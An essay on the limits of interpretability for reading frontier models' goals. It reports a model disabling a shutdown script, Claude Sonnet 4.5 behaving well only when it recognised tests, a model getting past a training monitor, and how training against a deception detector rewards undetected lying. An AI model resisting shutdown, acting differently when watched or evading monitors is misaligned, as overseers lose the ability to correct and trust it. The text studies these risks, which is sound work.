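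Nanda also said that interpretability researchers find it easy to fool themselves. In one well-known study, David Bau's group edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the model gave directions to Rome, so the edit seemed to have replaced the stored fact. Later work found that if a prompt mentioned loving the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model also answered Rome. Nanda thinks the edit probably drowned out the original fact without removing it. He still considers the study valuable, and said that later researchers had found mistakes in one of his own papers. A company that thought it had deleted dangerous knowledge from a model could make the same error, with worse consequences.

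None of this made him want to abandon the field. He said he had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be "an incredibly big deal" to a high chance that it would be "a medium big deal". Wiblin summarised the hope as picking up 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time, with other techniques to fill the gaps. Together, those figures mean catching about 81 per cent of the concepts in use. This is a much more modest aim than a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe, though the two figures aren't directly comparable.

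Nanda said in his post that interpretability would probably not be his first choice for the first very powerful systems, and he mentioned monitoring the chain of thought as an easier gain. His team had recently used that method to investigate a model that disabled a script meant to shut it down. They read its reasoning, concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing its task, after which it stopped resisting. But Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he expected the chain of thought to remain valuable for only another one to three years, or until between mid-2026 and mid-2028. Developers might replace written reasoning with lists of numbers, which can hold more information. Models might also become able to plan without writing anything down, or to recognise that someone is probably reading. This forecast arguably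 supports a halt more than his doubts about interpretability do, because it concerns one of the best alternatives to interpretability.

Wiblin then asked whether it might be worth slowing AI progress somewhat to keep the chain of thought readable for longer. Nanda replied that he was "not a policy person" and would avoid the broader questions, but he praised the frameworks in which companies such as DeepMind and Anthropic commit to looking for certain risks and reducing any they find.

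### DeepMind gives up on full understanding

In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind publicly adopted his new position. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team announced that over the past year it had stopped trying to work out everything a network does and how, a goal known as complete reverse-engineering. It had been disappointed by the field's progress toward that goal, including its own.

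Several of its reasons concern how models behave. When researchers disable one part of a network to see what it does, other parts may compensate, which muddles the result. Newer models also reason at length, use tools and act over many steps, which makes their behaviour much harder to trace. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, but found that simpler methods worked better whenever it already knew what it was looking for. The autoencoders' reconstruction errors also showed no sign of going away. Other groups had made some progress on models designed to be interpretable from the start, but the team saw no sign that these would become cheap enough to use at the frontier.

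DeepMind's team now starts with a safety problem, finds a measurable version of it in current models (a "proxy task"), and tries the simplest methods first. Its main example came from Anthropic, whose tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found no misaligned behaviour because the model recognised the tests and behaved well. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model to be less aware of being tested, it misbehaved in about 8 per cent of cases. DeepMind's team acknowledged that the steering itself might have caused some of the misbehaviour, but thought this unlikely.

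In a talk that month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda said, with an expletive, that the pursuit of near-complete understanding had been basically useless for this problem. In the milder written announcement, Google DeepMind said it could not rule out that more ambitious work would succeed with enough time and money, and that it did not want everyone to stop trying. The team included the question of whether it was just giving up in its own list of objections. It answered "Maybe?" and accepted that, strictly, it was giving up on complete reverse-engineering. It denied giving up on making AGI go well, because it thought partial understanding would be enough for that.

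Supporters of a halt would dispute that last step. Partial understanding was enough to show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse when it was less aware of being tested, but would not have been enough to rule out dangerous goals in a model. The team itself warned that success on a proxy task can mislead. A lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test and still miss real strategic deception.

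The announcement drew strong objections from people who thought the whole field had lowered its ambitions. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* complained that people in large parts of AI safety research were no longer even attempting work that could solve misalignment. Another replied that most progress in the world comes from partial improvements, and a third did not expect anything to "solve" the problem but believed such improvements could greatly reduce the risk. A long-standing sceptic, who had left interpretability out of a 2021 survey of safety problems, called the outcome entirely foreseeable. His early pessimism is a small reason to take such forecasts seriously.

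### The case for continuing

Leo Gao of OpenAI replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), giving his personal opinion. He thought ambitious interpretability, which aims to understand models fully, was far from dead. He argued that full understanding is most valuable when a model's outward behaviour can't settle what it is doing, for example whether it is scheming. He compared the pragmatic approach to finding bugs with print statements, each of which reveals a little, and full understanding to using a debugger, which exposes wrong assumptions the programmer didn't know about. Understanding why a safety method works also helps developers predict whether it will still work on a very different system.

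Gao offered evidence of progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour using more than two dozen attention heads, units of a model's attention mechanism. Each head has 64 channels, so the explanation involved over 1,500 channels. His team could now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the team had done this in new models trained to be easy to interpret. It had not yet shown that the approach works on existing models, though Gao guessed that it could.

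Gao also acknowledged that the field had far to go. One demanding test of an explanation is to replace a model's real activations with those the explanation predicts, and see whether the model still works as well. According to Gao, every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise, so they measure progress with weaker tests. In the medium term, he hoped for a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a language model OpenAI released in 2018. He admitted that full understanding of neural networks "might not even be possible", but thought the potential benefits justified trying.

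One commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* called full human understanding unattainable, because a person can't hold all the detail in a large model. Another defended Gao, arguing that the pragmatic approach has limited potential. In this commenter's view, the more developers act on what their tools detect, the more they encourage models whose problems the tools can't detect, whereas real understanding might let developers correct the cause. But the commenter considered a research agenda promising if it could produce results with ten years of effort, perhaps with a great deal of help from AI, while DeepMind's team gave significant weight to AGI arriving within two to five years. Much of the dispute is therefore about how long researchers have, and an enforced halt would give the ambitious approach more time.

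Some researchers rejected this pessimism. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts of Stanford objected to the claim that the field had produced no major innovations, and listed cases in which it had helped engineers build better image classifiers and language models. These are good reasons to fund interpretability, but building a better classifier is a different task from ruling out deception. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* expressed confidence that researchers could build adequate tools before companies widely deploy superintelligent models. Goodfire is an interpretability company, so it has a commercial interest in that being true.

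The argument continued into 2026, when Yogesh called the pragmatic approach "quietly broken" in a blog post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, and told researchers to commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric.

### How far the testimony goes

This testimony is most reliable about the state of the tools in 2025. Amodei, Nanda and Gao worked at three competing companies and disagreed about what to do next, but each said that researchers understood only a small part of what happens inside a model. They knew this from their own work or their staff's. Their statements strongly support the premise that nobody could read a frontier model's goals at the time.

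These statements are also somewhat more credible because they were awkward to make. Nanda was admitting that a hope he had worked towards for years had not come true, and Amodei was telling customers that nobody fully understood his company's product. But both men also had something to gain. Amodei was recruiting researchers and arguing for export controls, and he told competitors that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage. Nanda's doubts supported the change of direction he was making. His team anticipated the suspicion that it had changed direction to prove its usefulness to Google, and denied it.

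The researchers' forecasts give some support to the premise that interpretability tools won't catch up in time, but much less than their admissions give to the claim that the tools fall short now. Knowing a field well doesn't make someone good at predicting its breakthroughs, as Nanda himself stressed, and the experts made conflicting predictions.

Nanda's main claim is also about superintelligence. He thought the first AI systems powerful enough to transform society would probably be far easier to evaluate and control than superintelligence, although still very dangerous if nobody checked them. A halt to frontier development would stop those systems too. His claim is a reason not to build superintelligence yet, but it doesn't show that the next frontier model will be too dangerous to build.

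None of the three men called for a halt in these statements, but this is weaker evidence against a halt than it may seem. Nanda declined to discuss policy. Amodei's doubts in 2025 were about whether anyone could slow the companies down, a political question on which interpretability researchers have no special authority. Neither argued that a halt would be unnecessary if it were achievable.

Supporters of a halt can legitimately cite this testimony if they keep to its scope. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Nanda in their book's supplement to show that the black-box problem was not solved in 2023, which is what he said. The title of his May 2025 post is easier to misuse because, quoted alone, it suggests that interpretability is uniquely unreliable and that Nanda was talking about current models. Opponents of a halt could mislead just as badly by quoting only "a medium big deal" and leaving out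 his three options.

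## Arguments about what reading a model could ever prove

Some critics argue that no tool could read certain facts from a model's internals, or that nobody could confirm the reading was correct. These claims depend less on the pace of research than does the forecast that interpretability tools won't catch up in time, which one good idea could overturn. If the critics are right, better tools may never supply the assurance that supporters of a halt say is missing. Only a few of these arguments are theorems, and those cover narrow cases.

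### Why absence is hard to prove

Suppose a model's mechanism for deceiving its developers uses ten features, and an inspection has a 1 per cent chance of missing each one, independently of the others. The chance of missing all ten, and so the whole mechanism, is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If the mechanism uses just one feature, the chance is 1 per cent. If it lies wholly in the part of the activations that the inspection tool leaves unexplained, the chance is 100 per cent, however well the tool explains the rest.

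The inspectors don't know whether the mechanism lies in the part of the model their tool can explain. If they think there is one chance in a thousand that it lies in the unexplained part, their overall chance of missing it is at least about one in a thousand. Raising the detection rate for each feature from 99 to 99.9 per cent would barely change that. The overall chance depends mostly on whether the tool's gaps are systematic, so that whatever hides one part of a mechanism also hides the rest.

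Some gaps are due to chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained feature dictionaries on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values. In one case, dictionaries with about 131,000 entries shared only 30 per cent of their features. The researchers concluded that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up a model's activations, not an exhaustive list of what the model uses. A developer could pool several dictionaries to fill the chance gaps, but not the gaps that all of them share.

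The mechanism may also not exist yet at the time of inspection. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 critique, quotes the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who wrote that a model need not have a plan for seizing power if it has never had the opportunity, any more than a factory cleaning robot needs a plan for finding itself in a jungle. The model might still take the opportunity if one came. Developers can keep inspecting the model while people use it, since a plan would have to form at some point, but they would then have to catch the plan in time and could no longer certify the model before release.

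The arithmetic here is beyond dispute, but nobody has proved that dangerous mechanisms tend to fall into the gaps.

### Many explanations for one network

Even if an inspection finds a mechanism that accounts for what a model does, a different mechanism might account for it equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can single out one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the standards of mechanistic interpretability single out one explanation of a network. They used networks small enough to list the candidate explanations.

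Their first example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They searched for explanations from two directions:

- **Starting from the network.** They listed every circuit, meaning a subset of the neurons and connections that links inputs to output, and kept those that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 readings each, or 45,543 explanations in all.
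- **Starting from an algorithm.** They took two different algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could be carrying out each algorithm's steps. To pass, a match had to respond to interventions correctly, so that changing a step's value inside the network changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed, with 159 perfect matches between them.

As a network's hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one explanation by the first method, and fewer than 2 per cent did by the second. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four functions. Preferring the simplest explanation still did not narrow them to one.

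These counts overstate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they only place the same algorithm in different neurons, and every explanation of the XOR network gives the same answers to the same inputs. The researchers acknowledge that the problem might not carry over to large language models, though they think someone would have to show why it goes away. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

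They also offer the pragmatic reply that an explanation of a network might be good enough if it lets people predict and control what the network does. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions, and nobody needs to choose between them. This is a good answer for everyday engineering. If a model might have a hidden goal, however, developers need to predict what it will do in situations they haven't tested, and two explanations that agree on every test can disagree about those situations.

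*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proves that the problem arises in a very small system and shows how to solve it there. The input is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. A researcher who switches off B finds that A alone reproduces the behaviour, and may conclude that A is the mechanism. Another who switches off A may conclude the same about B. Neither explanation is simpler than the other, because A and B are interchangeable. If the behaviour were harmful, removing only A would leave it unchanged.

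A better experiment forces each part to 1 in turn while the input is 0. Forcing A to 1 makes the output 1, which the B-only explanation does not predict. Doing the same to B rules out the A-only explanation, leaving the one that includes both parts. The proof therefore shows that one common test is too weak, and that a more demanding test can remove the ambiguity. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls finding them an open problem.

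### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

The salmon in that paper's title comes from a 2009 neuroscience study. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis, which found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. They had made many comparisons without correcting for the number, so some showed a false response by chance. The equivalent in interpretability is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, so any explanation of what it has learned must be wrong.

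*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a test on BERT, an older language model. Probes trained on each of its layers could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing. The researchers then trained probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. These probes did so well that the real model's results were not statistically distinguishable from theirs at any layer.

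Other findings held up in the comparison. Probes still identified parts of speech better from the real model's middle layers than from the random copies, though the gap was much smaller than the gap over a simple baseline. Much of the grammatical information was already in the individual words and passed through random layers intact. In a test of whether another small model represents the locations of places, its final layers did clearly better than versions with randomised layers.

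Sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that automatic scores for how interpretable a model's features are don't separate trained models from ones with random weights. A large set of plausible feature labels is therefore weak evidence that anyone has found what a model learned.

This is mostly a problem of poor practice, and it is easy to fix. Researchers can run the same analysis on randomised versions of a network and report only results stronger than those the randomised versions produce. Twenty versions are enough for a conventional test of statistical significance. Passing this test would show that training produced some structure in the network, but not that the researchers have described it correctly.

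According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that existing methods for matching an algorithm to a network's internals can, in general, produce explanations even for random networks. The risk is greater when researchers allow very flexible ways of matching the two. Researchers can restrict this flexibility only by assuming something about how the model stores information.

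### Too few confirmed cases of deception

To measure how often a deception detector works, researchers need cases where they know a model is deceiving someone and cases where they know it is honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), all of Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks such cases. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome.

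A false statement is easy to recognise, but whether it counts as deception also depends on what the model believes and wants. The researchers compare a stick insect, whose body misleads predators without any decision, an opossum that plays dead by instinct, and a poker player who bluffs based on what an opponent will think. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice probably resembles the opossum. A detector that catches it may have learned to recognise a reflex, and might miss a model that misleads users based on what they will think.

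Role-play causes a second difficulty. MASK, a test of honesty that xAI has used in its risk management framework, includes a prompt that casts the model as a Secret Service agent who guards classified documents under the White House and has a security breach to hide from the US President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was well, but added stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice. This would count as dishonest under MASK. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the situation was real, and an actor who speaks false lines isn't trying to fool the audience. When they asked Gemini who was most likely to write prompts like these, it very often named an AI safety researcher or a machine learning engineer.

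The prompt may also change what the model believes. The researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini then said it was Qwen, and the researchers had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise. Telling Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They think the first prompt may have changed Gemini's beliefs about its identity, which would make its false answer an honest mistake.

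Smith and colleagues considered several ways around these problems. Researchers could label a case as deceptive when the model's written reasoning admits to it, but a detector trained on those cases might learn only to recognise talk of deception, and it would be untested on models that deceive without admitting it in writing. Researchers could also deliberately train false beliefs into a model, but they would still have to establish that the model holds them. Finally, they could hope that a detector trained on simple cases works on serious ones. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they point out that nobody can currently check.

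This weakens the assurance that either side can draw from a detector. A good detector may already exist without anyone being able to show that it works well. The researchers add that developers would need evidence of a detector's value before its warnings led them to do something as costly as pausing a model's deployment. Black-box methods face the same difficulty, so the difficulty is not a reason to prefer them.

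The argument rests on case studies and the nature of belief, and its proponents don't think the problem is insurmountable. Biologists can identify strategic deception in some animals, and the proponents expect that people could in principle do the same with AI systems. They are most hopeful about studying models that act as well as talk, because an action that contradicts a model's statement is much better evidence of what it believes. However, the clearest examples may come only from models capable enough to deceive people in earnest, and developers would want a proven way to detect deception before building those.

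### Whether dangerous behaviour has a component of its own

MIRI expects a superintelligence to have no dedicated "badness" circuits. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* makes a similar argument against enumerative safety, the hope of listing all of a model's features and checking them for dangerous ones. It calls this strategy doomed from the start, mainly because no feature is good or bad in itself. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a dangerous model or to one that can recognise a dangerous object. Similarly, knowing how dangerous individual atoms are is little help in judging the molecules they form.

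The critique gives the example of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. This knowledge probably draws on features for the date, the model's location and what its users need, all of which a useful assistant requires. Removing these features would make the model worse at its job, and inspecting them one at a time would reveal nothing alarming. This also weakens the ten-feature illustration above, since an inspector might find all ten features without recognising what they do together.

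However, a detector may need only something that reliably accompanies deception, rather than a component that causes it. Smith and colleagues point out that interrogators can catch liars partly because lying tends to make people stressed, even though people can lie without being stressed. A model might similarly have a feature that tracks whether a statement is true, whoever made it, and a lie detector could use that feature.

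They treat the existence of such a shared signal as an open empirical question. In the easy case, some feature is always active when a model deceives. For a harder case, they describe a chess program that often makes discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, yet the program may contain nothing that represents them, because it finds each one separately by searching through possible moves. Deception could arise in the same way, though the researchers don't find that exact mechanism very plausible for language models. At present, models that deceive strategically mostly have to write out their plans, which gives developers a shared signal without examining the model's internals.

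The claim that bad behaviour has no circuit of its own is a conjecture. If it's true, checking features one at a time won't reveal bad behaviour, but examining how they act together still might.

### Whether a huge model has a short explanation

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott object to mechanistic interpretability because of the size of the models. They observe that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might fill a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. Such an explanation would have to compress the model by a factor of at least a billion. If this were possible, they argue, nobody would have needed such a large model.

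Hendrycks and Hiscott accept that a summary can capture a model's main patterns, but argue that it will leave out the unusual cases that don't follow simple rules. Much of a model's complexity exists to handle those cases, and risks often arise there. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists don't try to predict by following each molecule.

*The limited upside of interpretability* suggests that an advanced AI and its environment may be computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to let them run. It cites the Human Brain Project as a cautionary example. The project spent $1.6 billion trying to build a predictive model of the brain and, by this account, failed for that reason.

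A commenter on *The limited upside of interpretability* gave the best answer to both arguments. Nobody can predict each move of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, without running it, but someone who understands roughly how it works can predict that it will win. A safety question such as "Will this system try to kill us?" might also have a short answer that people can find without much effort. The commenter imagined finding the computation by which a model checks whether it is still in a test, changing the result, and seeing the model behave very differently. He called this scenario unrealistically optimistic, but said that nothing in the argument ruled it out.

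The original post's author agreed that such coarse facts might be readable, but was somewhat pessimistic. Meteorologists, too, forecast storms without tracking molecules. So the compression argument is much stronger against explaining everything a model does than against answering one question about it. The argument is somewhat stronger when that question is whether a model would ever do something terrible, because the answer depends on rare cases that summaries omit.

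Both arguments are about plausibility, and neither proves a limit. Hendrycks and Hiscott don't use theirs to support a halt. They recommend working with patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach Hendrycks helped develop, and they think developers can make significant progress on safety without a mechanistic understanding.

### Claims of impossibility

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that it would be impossible for an advanced AI to accurately explain some of its decisions, and for people to understand some of the explanations it could give. This may well be true, but it leaves open whether the decisions that matter for safety are among those that could not be explained or understood.

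Arguments of this kind often appeal to Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s about computer programs. It shows that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or all lack it. The theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs, and engineers have produced such proofs for some critical software.

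Rice's theorem also depends on programs that can run without limit. A model that reads and writes a limited amount of text has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle someone could test them all. There are too many to test in practice, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of only ten tokens. A proof of safety would need a way to avoid testing every input, as well as a mathematical definition of the behaviour to rule out. No theorem shows that such a method is impossible for a trained language model, but nobody has found one.

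Optimists also rely on a conjecture. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. But they also argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism is true.

### Training against a detector

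If researchers overcame all these difficulties and built a detector that worked on today's models, developers would be tempted to use it in training, penalising a model whenever the detector flagged it. Yudkowsky's 2022 list of dangers includes the objection that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability".

The argument holds even if the model isn't cunning. Suppose that on some task an honest answer scores 8 points and a deceptive one scores 10, because the graders don't notice the deception. Developers then add a detector that deducts 5 points whenever it recognises deception. A deceptive answer now scores 5 if the detector catches it and 10 if it doesn't, while an honest answer still scores 8. Training reinforces the highest-scoring answers, so it would reinforce undetected deception if any occurred during training. The detector would stop flagging answers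 whether the model had become honest or had learned to deceive undetected, and the developers would lose the ability to tell an honest model from one they can no longer read.

Smith and colleagues mention a model that learned to get past a monitor used in its training, although it may have done so by reflex rather than planning. The scoring argument is simple logic, but whether training leads a model to the undetected option in a given case is an empirical matter that depends on how many blind spots the detector has, how easily small changes to the weights can reach them, and how many points deception earns. If the developers improved their grading so that honest answers earned 11 points, honesty would score best even against a detector with blind spots.

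Using a detector only to reject finished models creates much weaker pressure towards hidden thoughts than training against it does. A few dozen attempts reveal far less about the detector's blind spots than the enormous number of small corrections made during training. MIRI warns, however, that rejecting finished models can also favour hidden thoughts.

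## Controlled tests of feature dictionaries and lie detectors

Researchers can measure how well particular interpretability tools work now, which arguments about what such tools could ever prove don't settle. They give a tool a task whose answer they already know and compare its performance with that of the simplest alternative. The most informative tests so far have been of sparse autoencoders and lie detectors. Sparse autoencoders produce feature dictionaries, which were once the field's main hope for listing everything a model contains. Lie detectors have a narrower purpose, which is to tell whether a model believes what it says.

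### Spotting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published the experiment that most influenced the team's move away from sparse autoencoders. They had no list of a model's true concepts to check their feature dictionaries against, so they tested the dictionaries on the practical task of detecting whether a user's prompt asks for something harmful. They expected a detector built on a few well-chosen features to ignore accidental patterns in its training examples and so work better on unfamiliar prompts.

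The team used Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. They took harmful prompts from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get a model to do something it would normally refuse, such as asking it to play a character. They also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, for example by asking only how many words a dangerous request contained. The resulting dataset had 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples.

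Another 3,850 examples were out-of-distribution, meaning they differed in kind from the training data. They came from other collections and used other disguises. One of the new harmless prompts asked the model to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters.

The team compared three detectors. A dense probe used all the numbers in an activation at one layer. A single-feature probe used only the best feature in the dictionary, and a *k*-feature probe combined 2 to 50 features. The team scored them by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

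The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation examples and just over 0.999 on the out-of-distribution ones. The best single feature could not fit even the training examples. Combining features closed most of the gap, and a probe using about 20 of them was almost perfect on new prompts similar to the training examples. But it did distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution prompts, where the team had expected it to outperform the dense probe.

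The original dictionaries were trained on ordinary text, so they may have lacked features specific to conversations. Fine-tuning them on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team also trained dense probes on the dictionaries' reconstructions instead of the original activations. On the unfamiliar prompts, this lowered the score by 0.048 with the original dictionary and by 0.039 with a fine-tuned one. The dictionaries had evidently failed to capture some of the information needed to recognise harmful intent.

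The dictionaries had one success, which was to expose an accidental difference between the two collections. In an early version of the test, a feature for question marks separated them very well because only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison. That made the comparison slightly unfair to the dictionaries, since the dense probe would presumably have learned the same differences and then done worse on unfamiliar prompts.

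Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues could not tell why the dictionaries did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, or it may be one that the dictionaries failed to capture. The researchers called the result disheartening but not enough by itself to justify a change of direction. Other groups had also reported that dictionaries did poorly at removing knowledge from models and at steering them. DeepMind's team paused its research on improving sparse autoencoders but kept them as a tool.

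### A hundred more tasks

A single task might happen to suit dictionaries badly. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) covered 113 yes-or-no tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether a sentence was grammatical. It tested whether a practitioner who picks the best of five standard methods on validation data would get better final results if dictionary-based probes were added to the options.

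Under ordinary conditions, the practitioner would choose the dictionary for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result would get slightly worse. The researchers then made the tasks harder in ways they thought would favour dictionaries. They cut the number of training examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, corrupted some of the labels, or changed the test data. Dictionaries gave no consistent advantage in any of these conditions. In a direct comparison, they beat the standard methods on 2.2 per cent of the datasets.

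A feature's label can be accurate on the examples tested but fail on others. One feature, which an automatic labeller described as detecting "mentions of living rooms", scored 0.99 at this task in English. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, its score fell to 0.64 because the feature was not active on the French phrase at all. A feature labelled "deception" could have a similar gap, and a developer who relied on the label would discover it only by testing a case where the feature fails.

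Kantamneni and colleagues also found that the dictionaries' apparent successes tended to disappear when they improved the competing method. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for dictionaries on one dataset, using readings from every token in a prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the dictionaries' win rate rose to 19.6 per cent. When they also used every token for the ordinary probes, the rate fell to 8.7 per cent. They tested eight sparse autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, and the newer ones were not significantly better.

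Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both this study and DeepMind's, so the two are not fully independent. Both studies used small models. Still, results from 113 tasks are much harder to dismiss than results from one, and the researchers had designed conditions in which dictionaries might do well.

### Whether these were fair tests

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected to the DeepMind team's conclusion, arguing that even a perfect dictionary might not produce a probe that copes better with unfamiliar data. He thought the experiment tested a claim about classifiers, namely that they generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly concede that a complete list of a model's true features might have given only a mild advantage in their own study.

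One of the DeepMind researchers replied that harmful intent is a concept safety work needs, so a large gap between dictionaries and ordinary probes counts against dictionaries whatever its cause. He added that many results had changed his mind, and that if dictionaries were as good as people had hoped, it "really should not be this hard to find good use cases".

Another commenter on the experiment suggested that a dictionary might have found the model's own concept of harm, which differs slightly from the one in the researchers' labels. He compared this to a general who recruits foreign troops with their own idea of honour, and who will predict their behaviour better by understanding that idea than by looking for his own. If this is right, dictionaries could be bad at finding concepts that people define but still useful for identifying a model's goals. The experiments don't test this.

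Marks thought a fairer test would let people choose which features a detector may rely on, based on what each feature means. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar, using a language model to rank the features by relevance. Dropping the least relevant features raised the scores on two tasks by 0.024 and 0.052, but recovered only a little of the performance the probes lost on unfamiliar data.

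Marks also argued that a probe that only produces a score is a rival to interpretability, because it explains nothing. By that standard, the near-perfect detection of harmful requests is encouraging for monitoring but does not show that anyone can read a model's goals. People could label thousands of harmful requests by reading them, but they have no comparable labelled collection of models with hidden goals.

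Some later work is more encouraging. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained dictionaries only on medical questions and answers. These accounted for 15 to 20 per cent more of the variation in the model's activations than general-purpose dictionaries did, and had features for specific ideas such as infectious mononucleosis. The researchers, who work at the company Parsed, argue that narrow dictionaries can learn every feature their subject requires. They note that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but a general-purpose dictionary of 34 million entries had features for only about 60 per cent of them. A narrow dictionary would help a hospital that wants to know how a model handles diagnoses, but it would be less useful to someone looking for a hidden goal, because they wouldn't know which subject to choose.

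Attribution graphs, which trace how a model produced one particular output, also have a modest success rate. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers wrote in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's online research journal, that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They said the share was hard to quantify and that their published examples were successes. The researchers judged success by their own satisfaction, without a known right answer to check against, so the share of prompts they explained correctly could be lower. A quarter is enough for learning how models work, because scientists can choose which prompts to study, but someone investigating a suspicious action has to explain the prompt that led to it.

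### Detecting lies that someone requested

A lie detector doesn't need to describe a whole model, so it could succeed where dictionaries have failed. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published the best-known attempt in February 2025. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues instructed a model either to be honest or to deceive, and trained a probe on its activations as it processed simple factual statements. The score for a new response is the probe's average reading over all its tokens. Apollo also tried probes based on dictionary features, but they did worse than probes trained directly on activations.

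Apollo set its probe's alarm threshold to flag 1 per cent of ordinary, harmless responses, and reported that the probe then caught 96 per cent of deceptive responses in a role-playing test.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt the probe and could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent mistake in Apollo's published code. The probe judged each response by its average reading across tokens, but the code set the threshold from individual token readings pooled across all the harmless responses. When they set the threshold as Apollo had described, the probe caught 73.2 per cent of deceptive responses, down from 96 per cent. Apollo had warned that its thresholds were unstable and that small choices, such as which layer to read, could change the results considerably.

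### Rare lies among a million responses

Even with the original figures, most of a detector's alarms in ordinary use would be false if deceptive responses are rare, as they probably are. Suppose a model writes a million responses, 100 of them deceptive, and a detector catches 95 per cent of the deceptive ones while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 95 deceptive responses and 9,999 honest ones, so less than 1 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

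A company also couldn't tell from the total number of alarms alone whether its model was the honest one or the deceptive one. A completely honest model would set off about 10,000, only 94 fewer than the deceptive one, and the total would typically vary by about 100 in either direction by chance alone.

The detector is still useful as a first filter. About one in 106 flagged responses would be a lie, compared with one in 10,000 responses overall. Running a probe adds little computation, because the model has already computed the activations it reads. If a careful review cost 10 cents per response, checking every response would cost $100,000, and checking only the flagged ones would cost about $1,000. This is why Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues expect probes to be useful for monitoring frontier models today, even though they no longer expect dictionaries to transform the field.

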